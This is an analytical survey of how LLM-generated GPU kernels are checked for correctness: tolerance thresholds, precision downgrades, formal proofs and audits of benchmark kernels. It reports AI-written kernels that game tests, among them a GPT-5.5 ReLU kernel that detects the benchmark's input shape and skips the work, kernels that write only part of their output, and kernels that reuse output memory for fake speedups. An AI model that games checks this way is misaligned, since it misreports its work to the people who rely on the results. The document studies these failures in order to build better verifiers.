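The gate most relevant to precision downgrades gives the kernel FP16 inputs and uses the size of the error to test whether the kernel still keeps an FP32 running total. FP16 numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so an FP16 total of ones stops growing at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. In Shah and Shrestha's calibration, a kernel with an FP16 total had a 3.5% error at 2,048 terms, above the gate's 2% threshold. With shorter sums, the same fault can stay below the threshold.

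### The audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Sarkar argued in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* that closeness tests at one shape miss serious bugs, but the evidence came from bugs planted in a small set of kernels. Shah and Shrestha instead audited kernels that another group's pipeline had accepted. These came from Dr. Kernel, a public collection of 8,920 worked examples for training models to write Triton code. Shah and Shrestha started with the 3,134 kernels in seven classes of operation, including matrix products, softmax and normalization, and kept those with a recorded speedup. They then removed kernels without floating-point inputs and kernels that failed because of Shah and Shrestha's own software, which left 2,638. The collection doesn't record correctness separately, so "accepted" means only that the pipeline had timed the kernel and recorded a speedup.

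Of these kernels, 62.1% failed at least one gate. The table gives results for the nine numerical gates that applied. Two gates, for gradients and hardware limits, didn't apply to this collection, and the remaining gate checks only that the output stays on the same device as the input.

| What the gate tests | Needs a threshold | Kernels that failed | Share of applicable kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
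| NaN and infinity | no | 868 | 34.2% |
| Varied and extreme inputs | yes | 608 | 23.6% |
| Other shapes | yes | 420 | 18.1% |
| FP32 running total for FP16 inputs | yes | 352 | 13.8% |
| Reordered sums | yes | 351 | 13.7% |
| FP16 and BF16 inputs | yes | 287 | 11.3% |
| Subnormal numbers | no | 238 | 9.3% |
| Inputs that expose a bad order of addition | yes | 136 | 5.3% |
| Repeatability | no | 126 | 4.9% |

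Shah and Shrestha put most weight on a second figure, the 39.5% of kernels (1,043) that failed in a way that involves no threshold. This count includes failures at the NaN and repeatability gates, reused output memory, GPU errors and failures to run. It excludes failures at the gate for subnormal numbers, because many production kernels replace subnormal numbers with zero on purpose.

Most of the 39.5% comes from the NaN and infinity gate. Without it, that figure falls to 229 kernels, or 8.7%, while the 62.1% falls only to 42.9%.

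None of these figures is a count of precision downgrades. A kernel that keeps its running total in the format of its inputs fails the FP32-total gate when it receives FP16 numbers, but on an FP32 task the same code adds in FP32 and loses no precision. For matrix products, Triton's matrix-multiply instruction uses TF32 for FP32 inputs by default, so many kernels may have failed a threshold because of a default that their authors never changed. This doesn't affect the main result much, since Shah and Shrestha still find violations in 61.9% of kernels after removing the whole matrix class.

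Some downgrades show up without a threshold because they lose range as well as digits. One RMSNorm kernel in the collection returned NaN for ordinary inputs of about a million. A conversion to FP16 would cause this, though other mistakes could too. A million is above FP16's largest value, so it becomes infinity. The root mean square is then also infinite, its reciprocal is zero, and infinity times zero is NaN. A downgrade to TF32 or BF16 would not show up this way, because both have the same range as FP32.

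### Whether the verifier is just stricter

Shah and Shrestha also ran the kernels through their copy of KernelBench's original test, with its tolerances of 10⁻², and it accepted 93.7% of them. The test and the verifier disagreed on 1,501 kernels, of which 1,487 passed the test and failed the verifier, and 14 failed the test and passed the verifier. When they tightened the test's FP32 tolerance to 10⁻⁴, 1,263 kernels still passed it and failed the verifier.

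A stricter version of a test rejects everything the original rejects and more, so all its disagreements with the original go one way. They are therefore wrong to argue that a merely stricter checker would disagree in both directions. A better argument is that 958 of the 1,487 kernels failed a check that has no threshold, so at least those rejections don't depend on where anyone set one.

They offer four defences against the charge of strictness:

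- **Known good kernels.** Seven of their own kernels passed every gate that applied. However, they had used six of the seven to set the thresholds, and one passed only after they fixed a missing shape check that the verifier had found.
- **Threshold margins.** For most gates, the threshold was more than 100 times the error of a correct kernel and less than a fiftieth of the error of a wrong one.
- **Agreement with KernelBench.** On 1,030 kernels, their copy of the standard test gave the same verdict as KernelBench's own code 98.5% of the time. This confirms that they copied the standard test faithfully, but it says nothing about whether the gates are fair.
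- **Review by hand.** They examined 31 kernels that the standard test accepted and the verifier rejected. They judged 16 to be plainly broken, 8 to be wrong depending on the tolerance, and 7 to be out of scope.

The manual review is the most informative of these, and it suggests that many of the 1,487 are debatable. The sample deliberately covered every type of failure, so its proportions can't be applied directly to the whole group.

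In one clear case, a matrix product with a recorded speedup of 4.04 returned the same output memory on every call. Shah and Shrestha attribute its speed to this reuse.

### Whether anyone promised these properties

A kernel's author can reasonably object that nobody asked for correct handling of NaN. The task was to make a PyTorch program faster, and the tests used ordinary numbers. Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel is presented as a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module. If the module passes a NaN on and the replacement returns an ordinary number, the replacement has changed what the module does.

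They also have a practical reason to care. While developing their own kernels, they found two overflow bugs because NaNs appeared, one around step 250 of a training run. A kernel that turned NaN into zero would have hidden both bugs. This mistake is easy to make because CUDA's `fmaxf(x, 0)` looks like a correct ReLU but returns 0 when x is NaN, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

Veit's original scheme is more lenient than the verifier built on it. Under Veit's contracts, each kernel has a declared policy, and a violation is a departure from that policy. The policy can guarantee identical bits on every run, results that agree within a tolerance, or neither. It can specify that the kernel passes NaNs on, masks them in a documented way, or raises an error. It also covers the precision of the running total. If nobody wrote these choices down, Veit treats a disagreement between two kernels as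 an "unresolved scope question", not as proof that one has a bug.

Shah and Shrestha use the reference's behaviour in place of a declaration, but they don't apply this rule everywhere. In a second collection, of 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana AI, every kernel failed the full set of gates, largely because the kernels were written only for FP32. They set those precision failures aside and report that 20.2% of the kernels had other faults, mostly on new shapes.

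Designers of a benchmark or training run can easily settle this dispute in advance by stating the required properties in the task. Until they do, 8.7% is a better estimate than 39.5% for the share of kernels with faults that don't depend on a threshold and that almost everyone would accept as faults.

### Kuiper's proofs are about real numbers

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. Kuiper is a language for writing GPU code together with a mathematical specification, and its verifier accepts a program only with a proof that the code meets the specification. Martínez and Sorensen used Kuiper to produce verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's Level 1 tasks. AI agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrote almost all of the code and proofs, while a human planned the work and reviewed the specifications. The kernels also pass KernelBench's test at a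 tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

For simple operations such as ReLU and max-pooling, the specification fixes the exact floating-point output. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 such tasks, though their task-by-task list marks 22 as exact. The convolutions and general matrix products, where a precision downgrade gains the most speed, all have weaker specifications, which require only that the output approximate the correct real number.

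*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) uses "approximates" in an unusual sense. A floating-point constant approximates the real number it stands for. If x approximates r and y approximates s, then the floating-point sum x + y approximates r + s, and the same goes for other basic operations. These rules apply to floating-point numbers of any precision and put no limit on the error.

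Adding up 10,000 ones in an FP16 running total gives 2,048, for the reason given earlier. By these rules, 2,048 approximates 10,000, because each FP16 one approximates the real number 1 and every addition preserves the approximation relation. A proof of this kind therefore doesn't rule out a precision downgrade, however large the resulting error.

A real example comes from KernelBench's matrix-vector task. A simple kernel that added the products from left to right differed from PyTorch by up to 53.5 and failed the closeness test. Martínez and Sorensen switched to Kahan summation, which keeps track of the digits that each addition loses, and the difference fell to about 0.03. Both kernels satisfy the same Kuiper specification. (They describe the correct outputs as being of order one, but if the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, a sum of 2²⁰ products is about 262,000, so the larger error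 was probably around 0.02%.)

Martínez and Sorensen don't always regard this as a flaw. They describe Triton's use of TF32 as a different but "equally defensible" numerical contract. They acknowledge that Kuiper's relation is unsuitable for proving concrete error bounds.

### What real-number proofs do exclude

An optimizer can cheat a loose closeness test by lowering precision, approximating, or leaving work out. Proofs over real numbers don't stop it from lowering precision, but they are effective against the other two. A softmax kernel that writes zeros can't be proved correct, because in such a proof the constant 0 approximates only the real number 0, which softmax never outputs. Neither can a kernel that replaces a function with a slightly different formula.

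Vedadi Gargary and colleagues found both kinds of fault in kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for KernelBench Level 1. Two of the 100 kernels were empty but had still passed the benchmark's tolerance tests. A third replaced the exponential in a sigmoid with a Taylor polynomial, and no proof was possible because the two formulas are different functions of real numbers. That kernel may have been accurate enough for practical use, but the method has no way to specify an acceptable error.

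Their system, RESOLVE, is designed for fast kernels that use features Kuiper can't model. An agent first rewrites the candidate and the reference as much simpler programs, each of which must match its original's output bit for bit on every test. Agents then translate the simpler programs into Kuiper and prove that both meet the same specification. Of 14 kernels that went through the whole process, 11 passed, and two of the other three failed only because Kuiper lacked an instruction. The bitwise tests don't catch a precision downgrade, because if the candidate computes in FP16, its simpler copy must round the same way, and the proof then ignores the rounding.

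*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that existing CUDA, PTX and HIP kernels match their PyTorch references. It verified nine of ten kernels adapted from production libraries and found a data race in the tenth, where one thread reads a value while another may be writing it. The kernel discarded the value, so the race was harmless and no test of the output would have found it. LARK's model of the GPU stores exact real numbers, and the paper makes no claims about rounding or overflow. It leaves both to a closeness test, whose tolerance it reports next to the theorem. Other verifiers, such as *KernelArmor* (2026), prove only that memory accesses and threads are safe.

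Such proofs may be practical for a kernel about to enter production, but they take far too much time and compute for each of the many thousands of attempts in a training run. In RESOLVE, a kernel took a median of 143 minutes and 5.7 million input tokens. Making proven kernels fast is also difficult. The thesis *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026) notes that Kuiper requires a proof of the final, fully optimized program, and Martínez and Sorensen's kernels aren't yet competitive with hand-tuned code.

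### Proofs about rounded numbers

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, instead prove that a kernel performs the same FP32 arithmetic as its specification. An extra conversion to FP16 would change the values, so the proof would fail. They gave AI agents 30 KernelBench tasks, with up to five valid attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 produced kernels proven equivalent to the specification on all 30 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 18. The kernels were also proven thread-safe and memory-safe on 22 and 11 tasks, respectively.

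The method detected differences that few tests would. One kernel returned −0 where the reference returned +0. Another used `fmaxf` in a softmax and so did not propagate NaNs. On a third task, GPT-5.6 Terra had replaced the exponential function `expf` with `__expf`, a faster and less accurate version. The verifier treats these as unrelated functions, so the proof failed, and the model went back to `expf` in the next round. Proofs over real numbers would miss this precision downgrade, since Kuiper gives both functions the same specification.

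However, the specification also fixes the order of addition. A matrix product must add its terms one after another, as a simple loop does. A kernel that splits the sum between groups of threads would generally fail, even if it were more accurate, and so would one that uses tensor cores, because they add several products at a time. Browne and colleagues say that they aren't trying to produce fast kernels, and they prove equivalence for a sequential version of the code. Their theorem also compares the kernel with a formal model of the PyTorch operation, which may add terms in a different order than PyTorch does on a GPU.

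Real-number proofs therefore allow both reordering and lower precision, and these FP32 proofs allow neither. A proof that allowed only reordering would have to include an error bound, which guarantees that the kernel's output is always within some ε of the exact answer. Tools for proving such bounds exist outside GPU programming. *FloatLib* (2026), a library of verified floating-point arithmetic for Lean, cites VCFloat2, which derives rounding-error bounds automatically and can combine them with proofs about programs. Neither Kuiper nor LARK proves an error bound for its kernels.

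The worst-case bound γₙ, which is too loose for most tests, would work better in a proof. A proof has to hold for all inputs, so a single bad input rules it out. Converting two numbers to TF32 can change their product by about 2⁻¹⁰ of its value, and on some inputs all these errors have the same sign. The FP32 bound for a sum of n products is about n × 2⁻²⁴ of their total magnitude, which is smaller than the possible TF32 error when the sum has fewer than about 16,000 terms. For these sums, nobody could prove that a TF32 kernel meets the bound, though an FP32 kernel meets it in any order of addition. For longer sums, such as the 131,072 terms in KernelBench's sample task, the bound is wide enough to admit TF32 as well.

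## Whether a threshold can tell lower precision from reordered arithmetic

A tighter tolerance can keep precision downgrades out of FP32 tasks only if it is larger than the errors of correct FP32 kernels, which differ just in their order of addition, and smaller than the errors of downgraded kernels. If one tolerance did this on every task, nobody would need computed tolerances or proofs to catch downgrades. A matrix product is a good test case because it gains the most speed from a downgrade and its errors are easy to estimate.

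### The same downgrade on two kinds of input

Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, so each of its 16.8 million outputs is a sum of 4,096 products. The kernel rounds its inputs to FP16 or TF32, which have the same unit roundoff, and keeps the running sums in FP32.

If the inputs come from the standard normal distribution, each product has a typical error of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, by the method used earlier for the Stanford convolution. This and the other typical errors below are root mean squares. The typical error of an output is √4,096 = 64 times the error of a product, or 0.019. A typical output has a magnitude of about 64.

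KernelBench's original tolerances of 10⁻² allow an error of 0.65 on an output of 64, which is over thirty times the typical error. Only about 0.9% of outputs fail, all of them near zero, but that is enough to reject the kernel.

For the larger matrices in PyTorch's TF32 benchmark, the method predicts a largest error of about 0.17, close to the measured 0.1747.

If the inputs are instead uniform between 0 and 1, every product is positive, so nothing cancels and all the outputs are close to 1,024. The typical error is smaller than before, at 0.006, and the allowance is much larger. Even at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the allowance is 0.10, about eighteen times the typical error, so the kernel passes. At 10⁻³, a kernel that rounds its inputs to BF16 also passes, although its errors are eight times larger.

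These figures assume that the kernel rounds each input to the nearest TF32 number. If it cuts off the extra bits instead, every positive input gets smaller, and the errors accumulate rather than cancel. On the uniform inputs this lowers each output by about 0.67, which fails at 10⁻⁴ and passes at 10⁻³. PyTorch's benchmark must have used rounding, since cutting off the bits would have produced a largest error of around 0.45. Whether a TF32 kernel passes can therefore depend on how it converts its inputs, which a reviewer could easily overlook.

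### Correct FP32 kernels on the same inputs

A correct kernel that adds the 4,096 products from left to right in FP32 makes a small rounding error at each addition. On normal inputs, these errors add up to about 7 × 10⁻⁵, or 1/250 of the TF32 error. *MKEvolve* reports a similar figure from real hardware, where FP32 products of this size differed between GPU and CPU by 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ on average and by about 10⁻³ at most.

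An error of 10⁻³ can pass at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ because the allowance grows with the output. The largest errors tend to occur in the largest sums, and an output of 300 has an allowance of 0.03. The failures again come from outputs near zero. Their errors are somewhat smaller than average, around 4 × 10⁻⁵, but their allowance is only 10⁻⁴. A few in every 100,000 outputs have errors above their allowance, which makes several hundred failures in the whole matrix, so the check rejects a correct kernel.

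The same kernel would probably pass if it added in blocks. With 64 blocks of 64 products, the typical error falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and an error of 10⁻⁴ becomes extremely unlikely. On these inputs, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ therefore distinguishes between kernels partly by their order of addition, even though any order is supposed to be allowed.

The table shows the estimated share of outputs that fail when atol and rtol are equal. The last column accounts for only the error from rounding the inputs to the nearest representable number.

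| Inputs | Tolerance | FP32, left to right | Inputs rounded to FP16 or TF32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10⁻² | none | 0.9% |
| Normal | 10⁻³ | none | 17% |
| Normal | 10⁻⁴ | about 0.003% | 79% |
| Normal | 10⁻⁵ | about 3% | 98% |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ | none | none |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 10⁻⁵ | none | 7% |

On normal inputs, tolerances of 10⁻² and 10⁻³ both separate the two kernels. On uniform inputs, only 10⁻⁵ separates them, but it rejects correct code on normal inputs. None of the four tolerances works for both kinds of input, even though the operation, shape and formats are the same.

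PyTorch's default FP32 tolerances are stricter still. According to drisspg, they are meant to allow only for rounding error. They are too strict for a sum of thousands of terms, and a left-to-right FP32 sum would fail on a large share of the normal outputs.

Dropping the relative tolerance helps in this example. With atol at 0.01 and rtol at zero, both FP32 kernels pass and both downgraded ones fail. But the right absolute tolerance depends on the size of the inputs. In *MKEvolve*'s tests of 1,024 × 1,024 matrix multiplication, the largest FP32 error was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for inputs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and about 0.02 for inputs with a standard deviation of 10. A tolerance of 0.01 would reject correct code on the large inputs and accept almost any downgrade on the small ones.

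A check could also allow a few outputs to fail. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on normal inputs, the downgraded kernel has over 20,000 times as many failures as the correct one, but the usual check rejects both. A rule that tolerated failures in 0.1% of outputs would easily separate them. NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench has such a setting, and *MKEvolve* mentions an FP8 task from another benchmark, FlashInfer-Bench, that requires only 85% of outputs to pass. However, a kernel could then pass with a small part of the matrix completely wrong, such as the last few rows, where indexing mistakes are common.

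### Long sums of positive numbers

With uniform inputs, the two kinds of error are already fairly close at 4,096 terms. The FP32 sum has a typical error of about 0.0009, and rounding the inputs contributes 0.006. In a left-to-right sum of positive numbers, the FP32 error grows with n^1.5 because each addition rounds an ever larger running total, while the error from rounding the inputs grows with √n. The two are equal at about 23,000 terms.

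KernelBench's sample task sums 131,072 terms. With uniform inputs, adding them from left to right in FP32 gives a typical error of about 0.15, while rounding the inputs to TF32 adds only 0.03. A TF32 kernel that adds in blocks would therefore be about five times as accurate as the left-to-right FP32 kernel. No tolerance, whether picked by hand, fitted to data or derived from theory, can reject the TF32 kernel and accept the FP32 one.

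A benchmark can avoid this by restricting the order of addition. If it requires every kernel to add in blocks, the FP32 error on this task falls to roughly 0.01, and a tolerance can again separate FP32 from lower precision. However, kernels can then no longer reorder additions as they like.

Tensor cores are often detectable on such data because they round their running sums toward zero. A sum of 131,072 positive terms kept entirely in a tensor core would be too low by about 10, which is easy to detect. An optimizer could avoid this error by regularly moving partial sums to ordinary FP32 arithmetic, as Ootomo and Yokota did for a different purpose.

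On normal inputs, the FP32 error would overtake the TF32 error only at several hundred million terms, far more than any realistic matrix product has. Inputs that cancel are therefore much better than positive ones for detecting a downgrade, but KernelBench's task files have switched from normal inputs to uniform ones.

### The case for 10⁻³ over 10⁻⁴

Zhang and colleagues are the main defenders of a looser FP32 threshold than KernelBench's current one. They argue that 10⁻⁴ suits a comparison between two PyTorch programs that add in the same order, and that it is too strict for custom kernels. Their supporting estimate uses twice the correct unit roundoff, but they also tested the choice by scoring the same seven models at both thresholds. These are the results for single operations, with speeds relative to PyTorch using TF32:

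| Model | Correct at 10⁻³ | Correct at 10⁻⁴ | Speed at 10⁻³ | Speed at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 |

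The stricter check made most of the models look faster because the average covers only problems that a model solved, and the kernels that failed at 10⁻⁴ were mostly slow. Zhang and colleagues call this selection bias. GPT-5.5's average went from slower than PyTorch to 25% faster without any new code.

They are clearly right about the bias, and it affects any benchmark that averages speed over correct kernels. Two such averages aren't comparable if they use different tolerances. A measure with a fixed denominator, such as the share of all problems on which a model beats PyTorch, can't rise when kernels are rejected.

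Their explanation for the failures is less convincing. They attribute them to large reductions, such as layer normalization, batch normalization and softmax, whose reordering error comes close to 10⁻⁴. Reordering error can't explain a softmax failure, because the outputs of KernelBench's softmax task are so small that even a kernel returning zeros passes at 10⁻⁴. For layer normalization, *MKEvolve* measured differences of only about 10⁻⁶, though KernelBench's arrays may be larger.

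The speeds don't fit well either. GPT-5.5 lost 16 problems and its average rose from 0.90 to 1.25, so its kernels on those problems must have run at about a sixth of PyTorch's speed. For Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the figure is about a twenty-fifth. Kernels that slow are more typical of handwritten matrix products and convolutions compared with PyTorch versions that use tensor cores than of normalization, where memory access mostly limits the speed of both implementations.

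Four models lost 16 or more percentage points on KernelBench's single operations, while none lost more than about six on its short chains of operations. If reordering had caused these losses, the largest should have been on the chains, because errors build up from one step to the next.

The reference is a more likely cause of many of the failures. PyTorch uses TF32 for convolutions by default, and Zhang and colleagues don't say that they turned it off for the correctness test. A convolution like the one from the Stanford search has a typical TF32 error of 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is usually acceptable at a tolerance of 10⁻³ but not at 10⁻⁴. If TF32 was on, a kernel that computed such a convolution in full FP32 would fail at 10⁻⁴ because it was more accurate than the reference, and it would also be slow. A kernel that called PyTorch's own convolution routine would pass. *MKEvolve* turned TF32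 off in both PyTorch and the generated kernels because TF32 changed correctness results at 10⁻⁴.

This could also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro lost nothing and Claude Opus 4.8 only two points, if they relied more on library routines. Or they may have already failed the sensitive problems at 10⁻³ for other reasons. The table can't settle this because it gives only percentages, but rerunning the comparison against a double-precision reference would.

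The looser threshold also lets some lower-precision kernels pass, a drawback that Zhang and colleagues don't measure. Their hidden tests use four versions of the inputs: the original uniform numbers, those numbers multiplied by 3, those numbers multiplied by 0.01, and their negatives. When a task multiplies two input matrices, all four versions give positive products, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. At 10⁻³, a kernel that rounds the inputs of such a task to TF32, FP16 or even BF16 would pass all four tests.

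The hidden inputs catch a fault caused by the choice of formula rather than by reordering or lower precision. GPT-5.5 computed the variance in a group normalization as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This needs one pass over the data instead of two, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The error was below 10⁻⁴ on the original inputs, but it was 0.236 on inputs three times larger and 0.089 on inputs a hundred times smaller. A rule about formats would have accepted the kernel because it used FP32 throughout, and either threshold would have accepted it on the original inputs.

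### Tolerances fitted to correct kernels

Since the right tolerance varies so much, one remedy is to set it just above the measured errors of a correct kernel. Sarkar tried this in July 2026 on 26 kernels, 16 correct and 10 with planted bugs, in FP32 and FP16. For each operation and format, he took the largest error in each run of the correct kernel, found the 95th percentile across runs, and multiplied it by 1.5. He used the result as an absolute tolerance, with no relative tolerance.

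The fitted tolerances were usually 100 to 200 times tighter than the hand-picked ones. For FP32 matrix products, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 9.2 × 10⁻⁴. For FP16 attention, it fell from 0.05 to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 2,184. With the fitted tolerances, detection rose from 73.2% to 82.4% (2,034 of 2,467 runs) on the seven buggy kernels that had a correct counterpart, and false alarms rose from 0 to 20 of 1,882 runs of correct kernels.

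The gain is modest for such a large change in tolerance, partly because some of the remaining runs produce correct output and so can't be caught. In one softmax kernel, the bug fills unused positions at the end of a row with zeros instead of minus infinity, so they wrongly contribute to the sum. When the row length is a power of two, there are no unused positions and the output is correct. Detection of this bug rose from 28% of runs to 66% in FP16 and stayed at 61% in FP32.

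The planted bugs listed in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* are transcription errors, such as a missing square root or a wrong constant, and none is a precision downgrade. The experiment supports fitting tolerances in general, but it doesn't measure how well fitted tolerances separate lower precision from reordered arithmetic.

Sarkar's fitted tolerance of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ would reject the TF32 product from the worked example, whose typical error is 0.019. It might also reject the correct FP32 kernel in *MKEvolve*, whose largest error at that size was about 10⁻³. The tolerance depends on the operation and format but not on the length of the sum or the size of the inputs, so it is reliable only for data similar to that in the runs used to fit it.

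The FP16 attention tolerance has a similar weakness. It equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹⁶, and 2⁻¹⁶ is the distance between neighbouring FP16 numbers around 0.02. The 95th-percentile error was therefore probably a single step between neighbours. The steps are twice as large above 0.03, so a correct kernel that is off by one step there would fail.

Sarkar set and tested the tolerances on the same runs and on one model of GPU, so the false-alarm rate on new data could be higher than 1.1%. He suggests adding a relative tolerance and testing on held-out runs. Shi's 400 tuned settings, which had both absolute and relative tolerances, showed the same trade-off between missed faults and false alarms.

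PyTorch's developers test their compiler with a different kind of fitted threshold. PyTorch's *Allow higher fp16 tolerance for phlippe_resnet on CUDA 12.8* includes the log of a check that runs a network in double precision and measures how far both the compiled version and the ordinary one are from that result. The compiled version's error can be up to about three times the ordinary one's. In the logged case it was four times as large (0.00144 against 0.00036), and the developers raised the tolerance for that network.

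A ratio adapts to the size of the inputs and the length of the sum. In the worked example, the downgrade multiplies the typical error by about 250 on normal inputs and by more than 6 on uniform ones, so a limit of three would detect it on both. But adding from left to right instead of in blocks also multiplies the typical error by more than 5 on normal inputs. With a blocked reference, the same limit would therefore reject a correct FP32 kernel that adds from left to right, unless the limit included an extra allowance.

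### Checking each stage of a chain

An error in one step of a long computation may not show in the final output. *MKEvolve* tests this on two parts of a Transformer, an attention layer and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block normalizes its input, multiplies it by two matrices with the nonlinear function GELU in between, and adds the original input to the result. The researchers planted five bugs in the attention layer and six in the feed-forward block, and ran each bug 20 times.

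They compared two checks. The first applied a fixed absolute and relative tolerance to the final output. The second tested the output of every stage, with an absolute tolerance three standard deviations above the largest error in 20 correct runs.

Fixed tolerances did badly in BF16. For attention, 10⁻³ rejected every correct run, while 10⁻² accepted them all but missed two of the five bugs completely. The feed-forward block needed 10⁻¹ to accept correct runs, and at that level the check missed two of the six bugs completely and a third in most runs. The table shows how many buggy runs each check caught, using the best fixed tolerance that accepted correct runs:

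| Computation | Format | Final output only | Every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | FP32 | 80 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Feed-forward block | FP32 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Attention | BF16 | 60 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Feed-forward block | BF16 | 65 of 120 | 100 of 120 |

The extra work produced large gains in BF16 but almost none in FP32, where the stage-by-stage check also rejected one of 20 correct runs of the feed-forward block.

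Part of those gains comes from better tolerances, since the researchers fitted the stage tolerances but used round numbers for the final output. To separate the two effects, *MKEvolve* also reports a "feasibility gap", which is the smallest error of any buggy run minus the largest error of any correct run. A single tolerance can separate all the buggy runs from the correct ones when this gap is positive, but not when it is negative.

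In the feed-forward block, 15 of the 35 additional detections came from a bug that left out a step of the normalization. Its gap at the final output was positive (0.059), so a better final tolerance would have caught it every time. The other 20 came from a kernel that replaced GELU with an approximation that takes less compute. Its gap was negative at the final output (−0.0022) but positive right after the GELU (+0.016), so only a check right after the GELU could reliably catch it. The gaps come from just 20 runs, and more runs could shrink them but not widen them.

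Two of the eleven bugs are precision downgrades. In both, a matrix product keeps its running sum in BF16 instead of FP32. When the task was in FP32, both checks caught the bugs in every run, and for attention the gap was 112 times wider at the affected stage than at the final output. When the task was in BF16, neither check caught the bugs in any run, and the gaps were negative even at the best stage. This is probably because correct kernels also round each stage's output to BF16, which causes errors as large as those from the coarser running sum.

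A tolerance can therefore detect a downgrade much more easily when the stored results have more digits than the downgraded arithmetic. For a BF16 task, a tester can sometimes arrange this by having the kernel return its result in FP32, before the final rounding. But the tested code is then not exactly the code that will run, and an optimizer could write a kernel that switches to a more accurate method only when the output format is FP32.

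Stage-by-stage checks have a similar problem because they need access to intermediate results. *MKEvolve* has this access because its system builds large kernels from smaller ones that it tests separately. But many fast kernels merge operations to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. Testing the stages of such a kernel means either changing the code or giving up some of the speed that the reward is meant to encourage.

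## Whether random inputs at one shape reveal missing work

Skipping work usually causes much larger errors than lowering precision, so it should be easier to detect. But a test on random inputs at one shape can miss skipped work if the correct outputs are tiny, the inputs never reach the cases the kernel skips, the kernel fails only at other shapes, or the correct answer is the same for every input.

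### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

A kernel can pass KernelBench's softmax task, and some others, by writing zeros. Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 single-operation tasks and found four on which zeros pass in BF16. On two of them, zeros also pass in FP32.

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass in FP32 (10⁻⁴) | Zeros pass in BF16 (10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | yes | yes |
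| Frobenius normalization | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | yes | yes |
| Minimum | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | no | yes |
| L2 normalization | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | no | yes |

Two kernels in the team's own BF16 results exploited the softmax task. The task's input has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers. The average correct output is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the tolerance is four thousand times that.

One of the kernels cut each row into 384 chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately. The outputs in each chunk added up to one, so each row added up to 384 instead of one. The outputs were about 384 times too large but still only about 0.001, well within the tolerance of 0.01. The kernel would have failed at the FP32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴. It scored 1.741×, and for two days the team regarded it as their best result.

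The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output, and each row summed to 0.0026. Both figures match writing 1,024 of the 393,216 entries in a row, so the kernel probably filled in one chunk per row and stopped. It scored a 283× speedup, and the team investigated only because that is physically impossible. A correct kernel has to read 3.2 GB and write another 3.2 GB, which takes about 4.3 milliseconds at the 1.5 terabytes per second that Agarwal and colleagues consider achievable on their A100. PyTorch would have to take 1.2 seconds for the speedup to be real.

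Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a similar kernel for an AMD GPU, which combined a matrix product, dropout and a softmax over 16,384 classes. It requested 256 bytes more on-chip memory than the GPU has, and the software launched it anyway. The kernel returned garbage after 0.02 milliseconds, for a claimed speedup of 104.89×. Correct outputs are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ on this task and the tolerance was 10⁻³, so the garbage passed. Wafer now runs each kernel several times and requires identical bits. This catches the kernel because its garbage changes from run to run, but a kernel that always writes zeros would still pass.

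An earlier fix to KernelBench may have made the problem worse. In version 0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged many arrays so that each task on the first two levels would take 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100. At the old sizes, many tasks finished so fast that the fixed time needed to launch a kernel made up most of the measurement. But a softmax over a longer row has smaller outputs, so enlarging the array loosens the test.

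The mistake is easy to repeat. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 tasks of their own, based on recommender systems. In their first draft, the largest output of one task was 0.0125, barely above the BF16 tolerance. After they changed the initial values, every task had a margin of at least 38.9.

### Inputs that never reach the skipped cases

GPT-5.5 generated the ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged. The kernel relies on KernelBench drawing the inputs for this task uniformly between 0 and 1. It first checks whether the array measures 4,096 × 393,216, the size in the task file. If it does, the kernel returns the input. Otherwise it runs an ordinary, correct ReLU. Zhang and colleagues measured a 374× speedup, the highest in their study.

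A narrow range of inputs can also hide an honest mistake. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examines a kernel that should run a convolution, take the minimum over 16 channels, sum each column of 64 minimums, apply GELU and add a bias. One of its loops stops a step too early, so it sums only 32 of the 64 minimums.

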